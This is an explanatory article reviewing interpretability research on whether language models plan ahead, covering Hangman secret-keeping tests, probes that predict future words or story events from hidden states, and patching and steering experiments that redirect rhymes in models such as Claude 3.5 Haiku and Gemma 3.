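Hangman seems to test directly whether a model can keep a choice hidden. The model chooses a word, the player guesses letters, and the model has to answer according to that word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

In each game, a program played four turns and then copied the conversation into six branches. In one branch, it asked the model to reveal the word. In each of the other five, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the letters so far. To pass, a model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the other four.

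Baldelli and colleagues sorted the failures into four kinds:

- Leakage: the model had already given the secret away in the conversation.
- Over-confirmation: it confirmed the revealed word but also at least one other.
- State substitution: it denied the revealed word and confirmed a different one.
- All denial: it rejected every candidate.

These models write reasoning before each reply. In the basic version of the test, the program deleted that reasoning after every turn, as ordinary chat interfaces do. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that each model passed, with and without private text that carried over between turns.

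| What the model could read from earlier turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Conversation and all its private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Conversation and a short private memory, updated each turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The short memory is a block of text, usually under 100 tokens, in which a separate step records the secret word and the state of the game. Four existing memory systems, which mostly retrieve information from the public conversation, scored between 0% and 14%, no better than having no memory. The timing of the fork also made little difference, as GPT-OSS 120B passed 8% to 18% of games without private text when Baldelli and colleagues forked them after two, four, six or eight turns.

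In a second game, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. Without private text, the scores were 2% to 26%. The short memory raised them to 70% and 96% for the two GPT-OSS models and to 56% for the larger Qwen3, but only to 18% for the smaller Qwen3. The smaller Qwen3 scored 16% even with all its reasoning available. It often leaked its diagnosis, so a low score on this test doesn't always mean that the model has lost the hidden diagnosis.

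A game that Baldelli and colleagues played with Google's Gemini 3 shows the main reason for the low scores in the first row. In the summary of its reasoning, the model chose "GALAXY". When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the model could no longer read the text containing its first choice. Its new reasoning settled on "JUNGLE", and it answered no.

This finding concerns secrets that a model must keep across turns after a program has deleted the text containing them. When a model writes a couplet in one response, no text is deleted, and the hidden states at the line break stay available until the end. The successful versions of the test don't show an internal plan either, because the secret was written in the model's private text.

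### Is it impossible to keep a secret without private memory?

Baldelli and colleagues argue that the failures follow from a theorem. It covers any agent whose reply $y_t$ depends only on the public conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's new message $x_t$:

$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)$$

According to the theorem, no such agent can guarantee both that its replies are always correct for one fixed secret and that the conversation leaves at least one other secret possible until the rules of the game settle which secret it is.

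Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the conversation so far, and the player asks whether there is an A. The agent has to say yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "puzzle". But the agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same in both, and it can't be both 1 and 0. Making the agent random doesn't help, because the randomness would also be the same in both cases.

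The proof works only if the secret can be "planet" in one game and "puzzle" in another while the conversations are identical. An agent that always plays "planet" has a secret that never varies. Its replies are always correct for that word, and other words remain possible under the rules until the guesses rule them all out. It meets both conditions as the paper defines them, using only public text, so the theorem is too strong as stated. The proof does show that an agent using only public text can't keep a secret that varies between games with the same public history.

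The word could differ between games. An agent could derive it from the exact wording of the player's opening request, or from its own first reply, which may vary because of sampling. Anyone who knew the agent's rule for choosing the word could work it out, but the player wouldn't know the rule.

A language model seems able to keep the same hidden choice in every branch. The hidden states at the opening request are identical across branches, and the model can use them at every later position. If it represented "planet" there and used it in every reply, it would pass the test. The low scores therefore reflect how these four models behave and don't establish what a model without private memory could do in principle.

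Baldelli and colleagues found that the models had strong favourites when asked to reveal their secrets. The most common choice was "planet" for GPT-OSS 120B and "python" for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers also note that greedy decoding from a fixed prompt would always produce the same secret. But a model with a favourite word must still answer every guess according to it, and GPT-OSS 120B passed only 12% of its games without private text.

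### A later report of a choice

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why asking a model what it has chosen, though the simplest method, can mislead. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then has the same text and therefore the same hidden states. When the user asks for the number, the program samples each answer at random. If one run gives 7 and another gives 3, they cannot have contained different choices before the question.

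The problem remains even if the model gives the same answer every time. The question adds tokens, and the model computes new hidden states from them before it answers. The number may have first appeared in those states. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice.

Shkolnikov tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which had to choose among ten numbered options. When the prompt only told the models to choose secretly, their answers were spread over the ten options. When the prompt instead stated a secret choice, such as option 8, the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it. In another condition, the program sampled a choice and added it to the text, and the models later gave that choice in about 99% of branches.

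These results offer another explanation for a finding in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026). Luo, Xu and colleagues had models play similar guessing games, asked for the secret at different points, and interpreted changes in the answer as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the text contained no choice, and almost none when it did. On this account, the models held no belief about the secret and produced a new guess each time they were asked.

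The argument is sound for choices that are supposed to differ between identical runs. It doesn't rule out a choice that is the same in every run, like the word of the Hangman agent that always plays "planet". The spread of answers is evidence against such a choice here, because a model that had settled on option 8 and could report it would have answered 8 every time. But the comparison condition only shows that the models can report a choice written in the text. They may report one that exists only in their hidden states less reliably.

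The same caution applies to rhymes. If we stop the model after "His hunger was like" and ask which word it was going to end the line with, its answer may well be "rabbit". It could have inferred that from "carrot" and "grab it" after reading the question. A different model that wrote none of the couplet could presumably give the same answer.

### Narrow and wide distributions

Plain branching avoids this difficulty because it adds no question, but it can still mislead. Suppose 95 of 100 continuations from the line break end in "rabbit". The model may have planned the word at the line break, or it may arrive at "rabbit" separately in each one because few other words rhyme with "grab it" and fit a line about a carrot.

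Now suppose 60 end in "rabbit" and 40 in "habit". The model may represent both words at the line break, and the next few sampled tokens may determine which one it uses, even though the split looks like indecision. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) makes a similar inference about grammar. It sampled continuations of sentences that allow two readings, found some that fit each reading, and concluded that models can track several readings in parallel. That may be right, but a model could produce the same mixture if it represented neither reading until a later word forced one.

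Branching can't distinguish planning from improvising in general, because the outcome distribution depends only on the model's next-token probabilities. If one model planned its rhyme at the line break and another improvised, but both gave the same probabilities after every possible prefix, their outcome distributions would be identical at every position. Drawing more continuations wouldn't help tell them apart. Branching also can't tell a stored plan from a recomputed one.

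Branches that end in "rabbit" probably contain "starving" in the middle of the line more often than other branches do, but this wouldn't show that the model had chosen "rabbit" in advance. Once the model has written "starving", "rabbit" becomes a more likely ending, so we would see the same pattern even if the model hadn't yet chosen an ending when it wrote "starving".

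## Reading future words from hidden states

A model that plans its rhyme and one that improvises could have different hidden states even if their outcome distributions are identical. The simplest way to examine these states is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the later text, such as the rhyming word, from a hidden state.

### How to train and score a probe

To look for "rabbit" at the line break, researchers would give a model several thousand first lines and let it finish each couplet. From each run they save the hidden state at the line break and the word that ends the second line. They train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest, without changing the language model. A linear probe gives each candidate word $w$ the probability

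$$\hat p(w\mid\mathbf{h})=\operatorname{softmax}_w\left(\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_w\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state at one position and layer. Training adjusts the vector $\mathbf{u}_w$ and the number $b_w$ so that the word the model went on to write gets a high probability. Some researchers use a small neural network instead, which can also pick up patterns that depend on several coordinates of $\mathbf{h}$ in combination.

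If half of the test couplets end in "night", a probe that predicts the right word half the time does no better than always guessing "night". The first comparison is therefore with word frequency. Random sampling also limits how accurate a probe can be. If 60% of the continuations sampled from one line break end in "rabbit", no probe can be right about that prefix more than 60% of the time on average.

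A probe could also succeed by memorising which first lines go with which endings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, which they applied to probes for grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains the problem with the word "walk". A probe might label it a verb because it has memorised that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model represents about the word's role in the sentence. In the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, use that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on the result. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

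$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

For rhymes, we could give every first line that ends in "grab it" the random label "moon". If the probe learns "moon" about as easily as "rabbit", its success with "rabbit" may show only that the hidden state identifies the end of the first line. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, meaning that they did worse on random labels.

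Random labels can also control for position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To check this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on them. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rhyme probe that pools states from the whole second line would need the same control, because the last few words make the rhyme easier to guess.

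However, a high control score can come partly from the hidden state rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, even though the paper's other tests had suggested that this probe was the most selective. A random label still depends on the word, and the hidden state contains the word's identity, which the probe can use to predict the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as leaving open what the probe has used.

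### Why the visible text is the hardest baseline

The visible text is the baseline that matters most for planning. Let $X$ be the prefix, $H$ a hidden state that the model computes from it, and $Y$ the later word. Mutual information measures how much knowing one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The model computes $H$ from $X$ alone, and the random draws that later help select $Y$ do not depend on $H$ once we know $X$. The data-processing inequality then says that

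$$I(H;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

A hidden state therefore can't contain more information about "rabbit" than the first line does, and a good enough predictor given only the text can match any probe.

Predicting a future word can take less computation from the hidden state than from the text. A predictor that starts from the text has to find words that rhyme with "grab it" and choose one that fits with a carrot. If a linear probe can get "rabbit" from the hidden state at the line break with one matrix multiplication, the model has probably done most of that computation already. A probe that beats a strong text-only predictor is evidence that it has. If the text-only predictor is weak, the probe may beat it just because the model represents English better than the predictor does.

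Even then, the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose any later word.

### From the next few tokens to the whole response

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked what information a single hidden state contains about the next few tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an early open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York", and they asked whether the hidden state at "in" already contains information about "York".

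"Future Lens" tested linear probes, but got much better results by inserting the hidden state into a separate run of the model. The prompt for that run was ten artificial vectors, trained so that the model would continue as it had in the original text. At the best layers, near the middle of the model, this method recovered the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent token pairs.

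This is weaker evidence of looking ahead than it seems. In this method's formulas, the run that predicts "York" also receives "New" as text, so the prediction doesn't come from the hidden state alone. Pal and colleagues also kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which presumably favours stock phrases. For the token after next, accuracy was 26% where the model was least confident and 95% where it was most confident. A model may well treat "New York" as a unit, and completing it takes much less preparation than ending a line on "rabbit".

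Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a whole response from the prompt's hidden states, before the model had written anything:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which of four animals appears in a story
- which multiple-choice option the model picks after explaining its reasoning
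- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether it takes the right side on a factual claim

The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes for animals, options and correctness all beat random guessing, and the predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated with the true values. The probes still worked when Dong and colleagues trained them on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Asking the models directly worked much worse. Base models (those without training to follow instructions) gave estimates of their own answer lengths that had almost no correlation with the true lengths.

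Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. But random guessing is a weak baseline for testing this. A program that sees only the prompt's text could guess that a request for an essay will get a longer reply than a question about a date, and that a harder question is more likely to get a wrong answer. Without comparing the probes to such a program, we don't know how much of their success comes from anything the model has prepared.

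They also applied the probes at later positions in the response. When the probes predicted which animal a story would feature, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle, and rose again before the animal's name. They interpret this as the model starting with an outline, then focusing on more local word choice, then forming a clearer plan. However, they had trained these probes on hidden states from the prompt. The model may represent the same animal differently in the middle of a story, so the probes could fail there even if the plan were intact.

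### A reply from patching

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and then checked whether the model used the information the probe had found. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually at least 600 stories in total, and trained probes on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probes reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. (F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, up to a maximum of 1.) Two of the Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

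They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and patched the second prompt's hidden states into the first at every layer of the last token. The model wrote the second prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. Rhyme probes have likewise succeeded in models where patching at the line break had no effect.

This is strong evidence that the state at the end of the prompt doesn't control the animal, even if a probe can predict the animal from it. The state at another position still might. The patch didn't change the rest of the first sentence, so later tokens can still attend to it, and the model could work out the animal from there or have stored it at an earlier word.

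Hanna and Ameisen add that the text before the animal's name rarely prepares for it. One continuation mentions "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. Even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, there is little sign that the choice shaped the words leading up to it, so their second condition for planning probably fails too.

### Comparing compressed codes

A probe is a trained classifier, so its own abilities affect the score. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tries to avoid this. It trains one network to compress a block of hidden states into a single code from a fixed list, and another to rebuild the hidden states from the code. Neither network is trained to predict the future. The paper then counts how often each code for the computation before the first output token occurs with each code for a later state, and uses these counts to estimate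 the mutual information between the two.

For text from a formal grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens of the first output token. When the model had to find a four-node path through a graph, the earlier computation was more closely related to the second middle node than to the first. The paper suggests that the model may work backwards from the goal.

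The graphs also made it possible to look for answers the model didn't give. Each had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and none of the three shared nodes. For cases where the model found one correct path, the paper compared how much information the model's earlier computation shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. In models trained on next-token prediction, the ratio of the first amount to the second was 7.60 when paths had four nodes and 1.45 when they had six. These models solved 92% of the four-node problems and 60% of the six-node problems.

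The decoy makes this better evidence than a comparison with chance. But unlike the decoy, a correct path leads to the goal, and a model could represent the nodes near the goal without treating the second path as an option. The data-processing inequality also applies to the codes: compression can lose information but not add it. A low value may therefore mean that the hidden states contain little about the future, or that the code discarded it, so the paper compares values only within an experiment.

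### Events in stories

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) include the text-only comparison that the animal experiments lacked. They gave four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" 500 times each. Another language model then marked 23,355 main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, or as a combination of these. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human annotators accepted 91.9% of the marked events.

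Jung and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the types of upcoming events from hidden states at the end of each event. For each model, they trained the probes on 300 stories, chose the settings on another 100 and tested on the last 100. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on a separate embedding model's vectors for the same text. One version embedded the whole story so far, another averaged the embeddings of its parts, and a third used only the last three sentences.

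The table gives the average precision for the next event. Average precision is 1 if the classifier ranks every true case above every false one. A constant guess scores the proportion of cases that are true.

| Model | Probe on hidden states | Story so far, better of two versions | Last three sentences | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.472 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.430 |
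| Gemma 4 31B | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.473 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.466 |

The probes reliably outperform text-only predictors only for the next event, although they reliably outperform a constant guess for at least four events in every model and for nine in Gemma. Four events ahead, the probe for Gemma beat the constant guess by 0.160 but scored 0.022 below the better of the two main text-only predictors. A study that used only the constant guess would have reported a much longer horizon.

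The advantage for the next event may also extend only a short distance ahead. Events were only 344 characters apart on average, so the hidden state could mostly reflect what the model will write in the next few sentences. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a better text-only predictor might narrow the difference further.

They also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to push the output towards a chosen property. They took the direction that the probe for social events had learned and added it to OLMo's hidden states at every step of a new story. At the second-highest strength, the share of social events rose by 17.1 percentage points, and it fell by 24.4 points when they subtracted the direction. In Gemma, where a probe could predict the next social event about as well, steering didn't give this control either way, and strong steering ruined the stories. The OLMo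 result shows that the direction can affect what the model writes, but because they steered at every step, it doesn't show that the hidden state at the end of one event held a plan for the next.

### Three explanations of a readable future

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a probe might recover a possible future from a hidden state. The state may store relations from which that future follows, the model may have computed the future during the run, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct it. More than one of these can be true.

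A probe could be equally accurate on the couplet in three different cases. In the first, the hidden state at the line break represents the sound of "grab it" and the link between carrots and rabbits, but the model hasn't decided how the line will end. In the second, the model has combined the two and selected "rabbit", and only this would be a plan. In the third, the hidden state contains the sound and the subject, and the probe combines them because doing so improves its accuracy on the training examples. The transplant method in *Future Lens* has a similar problem, because the transplanted state passes through the model's remaining layers, which may compute the later token themselves.

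Sion tested whether a model's hidden state encodes the path the model did not choose. Each prompt described a small graph in which action A or B led along one of two branches to a reward, and Gemma 4 31B answered with one letter. A probe used the hidden state just before the answer to pick the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. Graphs were tested in related pairs, and the probe succeeded only if it was right on both. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, close to the 2.8% expected by chance. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%.

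The first version of the probe matched hidden states against fixed vectors for the candidate labels. Sion then replaced those vectors with the hidden states at the places where the prompt mentions each label, and the probe succeeded in 68.8% of pairs on the development data. This does not establish that the model represented the path it had rejected. Only two states were at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so the probe could have identified the state on the chosen branch and picked the other, without using any information specific to the rejected path. A control that did this succeeded in 81.8% of pairs.

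Sion therefore built pairs of graphs in which two states on the rejected branch swap roles, so a different state leads to the reward in each graph. The model's choice and the vectors for both candidates stay the same. A decoder that uses only this information must give the same answer for both graphs, so it can't be right more than half the time. The probe was right in 52.1% of cases (p = 0.18), but it identified the state that continued the chosen branch in 75.6%. This exploratory result covers one model and one type of probe, and Sion does not conclude that the model lacks such representations.

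### What a failed probe leaves open

Sion's first probe failed even on labels printed in the prompt, so its failure on the rejected path was weak evidence about the model. The redesigned experiment included a positive control, a case where the information sought is known to be present. In this control, the probe tried to identify the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. It was correct in 39.9% of cases at layer 56, the layer Sion had first selected, and in 75.2% at layer 40. Because accuracy can vary this much between layers, a search for "rabbit" at a single layer could miss it.

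The control score also rose with more training data, from 39.4% with about 218 examples to 62.1% with 421, 75.2% with 852, and 88.6% with still more. Each hidden state in this model has 5,376 coordinates, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Some probes in Sion's first experiment scored 80% to 93% on the graphs they had trained on but only 24% to 31% on new ones.

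The probe may also be in the wrong position. A model could represent "rabbit" at the last word of the first line, at the line break, or only after the second line has begun. A probe at one of these positions gives little evidence about the others.

Finally, the hidden state may contain the word in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two coordinates have the same sign when the model is going to write "rabbit" and opposite signs when it is going to write "habit". If all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither coordinate predicts the word on its own, and no weighted sum of them separates the two cases. A small neural network could learn this rule, but it could also learn to work out the rhyme from the sound of the first line, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model had already chosen the word.

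## Changing hidden states to redirect a rhyme

A probe may detect the word "rabbit" in a hidden state even if later computation doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the model's output changes.

Couplets suit this kind of experiment because the first line limits which words can end the second, but the model doesn't write that ending until about eight tokens later. Researchers can therefore test separately whether an edit changes the ending and whether it changes the words leading up to it. They can also easily check whether the endings rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

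### Patching and steering

Activation patching combines two runs of the same model. Ma and Rui use pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear" as its last word. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the "fear" line and save the hidden state at one position and layer, for example at the line break after layer 33.
2. Run the model on the "fright" line. When it reaches that layer, put the saved state in place of its own at the same position.
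3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and let the model write the second line.
4. Repeat with fresh random draws and count how often the line rhymes with "fear".

In one run, Ma and Rui patched the state at the word "fright" itself, and the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". The prompt did not contain "fear", so the new rhyme must have come from the patched state.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. To steer from rhyme $s$ to rhyme $t$, researchers run the model on many first lines with each rhyme and average the hidden states at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. They then add the difference between the two averages during a new run:

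$$\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}\;\leftarrow\;\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i}+\alpha\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(t)}_{\ell,i}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(s)}_{\ell,i}\right)$$

Averaging removes much of what is specific to each line and keeps what lines with the same rhyme have in common. With $\alpha=1$, the vector is as large as the average difference between the two groups. Maar and colleagues found that values slightly above 1 worked more consistently, and both they and Ma and Rui used 1.5. A patch replaces whatever else the state contained, such as the subject of the line, whereas steering leaves most of that in place.

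### The carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The carrot couplet comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers edited features, the sparse, usually interpretable components that an auxiliary model splits a language model's computation into. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

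When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, and Haiku ended the line with "green", which no longer rhymes. They then made the same kind of edit at each token in turn. It had an effect only at the line break, the only place where these features were active.

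The edit at the line break changed the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself, which is evidence of backward planning. The "rabbit" features there promoted other features that are typically active before phrases such as "like a", and without the "rabbit" features the comparison disappeared.

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the injection in a random sample of 25 poems, using "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" injected, the second line was "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it ended in "a lone white rabbit". In both lines, the earlier words lead up to the final word. Another line they list as a success ends in "a timid hare", so the injected feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

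The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a goal that researchers inserted, and it could be high even if Haiku rarely formed such a goal itself. Suppression is closer to a test of normal behaviour, since it removes something the model computed on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the auxiliary model lacks features for the other planned words, or Haiku doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that their published examples are successful cases.

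Anthropic describes the result as showing "adaptive flexibility" as well as planning. The rest of the line follows whichever goal is present at the line break. But the researchers changed the goal before the line began, so Haiku didn't have to adapt a half-written line to a new goal, as it would if a user interrupted it.

### Steering 23 open models at one token

Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these edits. Maar and colleagues therefore designed a simpler test for open models. They applied it to 23 models, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. The models have 1 to 32 billion parameters and come from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 families.

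They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as words rhyming with "night", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. They computed steering vectors from 85 of the lines and tested them on the other 20, sampling 50 couplets per line. They added each vector at one token and one layer. For every model and pair of rhymes, they reported the layer and position that worked best, which may make the effects look slightly larger than they would on new lines.

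In most models, steered lines rhymed with the new sound about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the original one. The exceptions were models that rhymed poorly anyway, such as the base version of Gemma 3 1B. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

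To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply a last word. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the preceding line about a house of "reddish brick". If the goal of rhyming with "brick" had shaped these words, the model should supply "trick" or a similar word more often than it does for other lines. All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. After steering, they supplied the new rhyme at close to the rate for ordinary couplets.

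An improvising model could also beat chance on this test if it ends its line as soon as a rhyming word fits. Suppose it writes "And stood for years, enduring every" without having planned an ending, and "trick" happens to fit, so it writes "trick" and stops. The shortened line will then make "trick" more likely than most lines do, because of where the model stopped.

Another of their measures avoids this problem. Maar and colleagues gave the model the same couplet with and without steering, and compared its next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ at each position in the second line. They counted the positions where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was above 1:

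$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The text is identical in both runs, so any difference comes from the edited state. In one example from Gemma 3 27B, after the line's first word, "Now", steering changed the most probable next token from "it" to "all", although the two distributions were similar overall. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones generally showed more divergence.

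The remaining difficulty is that a steering vector may represent more than the rhyme sound. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness and lamps, so their average hidden state probably represents those subjects too. A change of subject would also alter the words in the middle of the line. For some rhymes, Maar and colleagues spread the lines evenly over 17 last words, which should reduce this effect but can't remove it.

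A similar test used questions with one-noun answers. Each of 20 pairs contained a noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a", such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering towards "whale" at the end of a question made the model write "an" less often and "a" more often, and the articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. This looks like backward planning across a single word, but a vector computed from questions about elephants and whales could also represent the article directly, and the noun might then follow from the article.

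Maar and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B. In one question, there were seven keys and four were lost, and the model had to continue the answer "Now there". When they steered it towards an answer of one, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they instead added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1", so steering had done more than change the verb. This question was their best case, though. On average over the ten test questions whose answer was three, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of samples and "1" in 9.0%, and one or two of those questions may account for most of the effect.

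Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with one billion parameters or more. Whether their rhyme results support this depends on where the steering worked. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

### The line break in Gemma-3-27B

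Ma and Rui studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and reached a much narrower conclusion. They first had each model generate its own completions for the first lines of 1,200 couplets written by Claude, then trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from hidden states. They compared the probe at the line break with one at the first token of the second line.

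The advantage of the line break grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion parameters, the interval for this advantage included zero, but the largest model in each family showed a clear advantage. On ordinary text, probes that predicted eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions based on word frequencies.

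That last comparison shows that the information is specific to rhyme, but Ma and Rui did not test the probes against a text-only predictor, such as a program with a rhyming dictionary. They acknowledge that the model might use attention to copy the rhyme word's sound to the line break but never use that copy at later positions.

They then patched hidden states, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair. The table shows how often the second line used the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

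| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B differs in that the best position to patch depends on the layer. In tests that patched one layer at a time, a patch at the rhyme word worked well in the early layers, while a patch at the line break did nothing. This reversed around layer 30, and at layer 33 a patch at the line break redirected 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff.

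The reversal makes sense if the model copies information from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, then retrieves it from there when generating later words. A patch at the line break before the copying has no lasting effect, because attention then brings in the original rhyme from the unpatched word. A patch at the rhyme word after the copying is too late to change the information at the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B there was no such transfer, and patches at the rhyme word stayed effective throughout.

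To find what does the copying, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching any one head, or the top three together, had no effect, but patching the top five together redirected 46% of lines.

Those heads' outputs can also reflect other differences between the two prompts, so Ma and Rui isolated the part that comes from the rhyme word. They first ran the "fright" prompt with only the state at the rhyme word replaced, and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then ran the unmodified prompt and inserted only those outputs. This redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Using five random heads had no effect. Adding more heads to the top five reduced the share of redirected lines, to 32% with fifteen heads.

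Patching the layers' small neural networks at the line break had no effect either. This suggests that the line break affects the rhyme mostly through information copied from the rhyme word. If Gemma-3-27B had chosen a particular word such as "night" at the line break, we might expect those networks to contribute.

### What an edit at the rhyme word can show

The two papers hardly disagree about the data, but they differ over whether redirecting the rhyme from the rhyme word is evidence of a plan. Where they tested the same models, both found that edits at the rhyme word work widely and that edits at the line break work in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The only other model in which Maar and colleagues found an effect at the line break was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin's intervention at the line break had no effect.

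Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and researchers replace that word's hidden state with the one for "fear". Any later position that attends to that word for the rhyme will now get "fear". An improvising model, which would attend to it only when generating the last word of the next line, would still write "appear". The edit may just have changed which word the model rhymes with, much as changing the prompt would.

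The layers where these interventions worked support this reading. Four of the five successful patches that Ma and Rui give as examples were at the rhyme word in layers 0 to 2, where the model has done little processing that could make the state more than a representation of the word itself. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the rhyme word typically worked best in lower layers.

The line break has no sound of its own. If changing its hidden state changes the rhyme while "fright" is still in the prompt, the model must have stored information about the rhyme at the line break and used it from there. An effect from changing the hidden state at the rhyme word would not be evidence of this intermediate storage.

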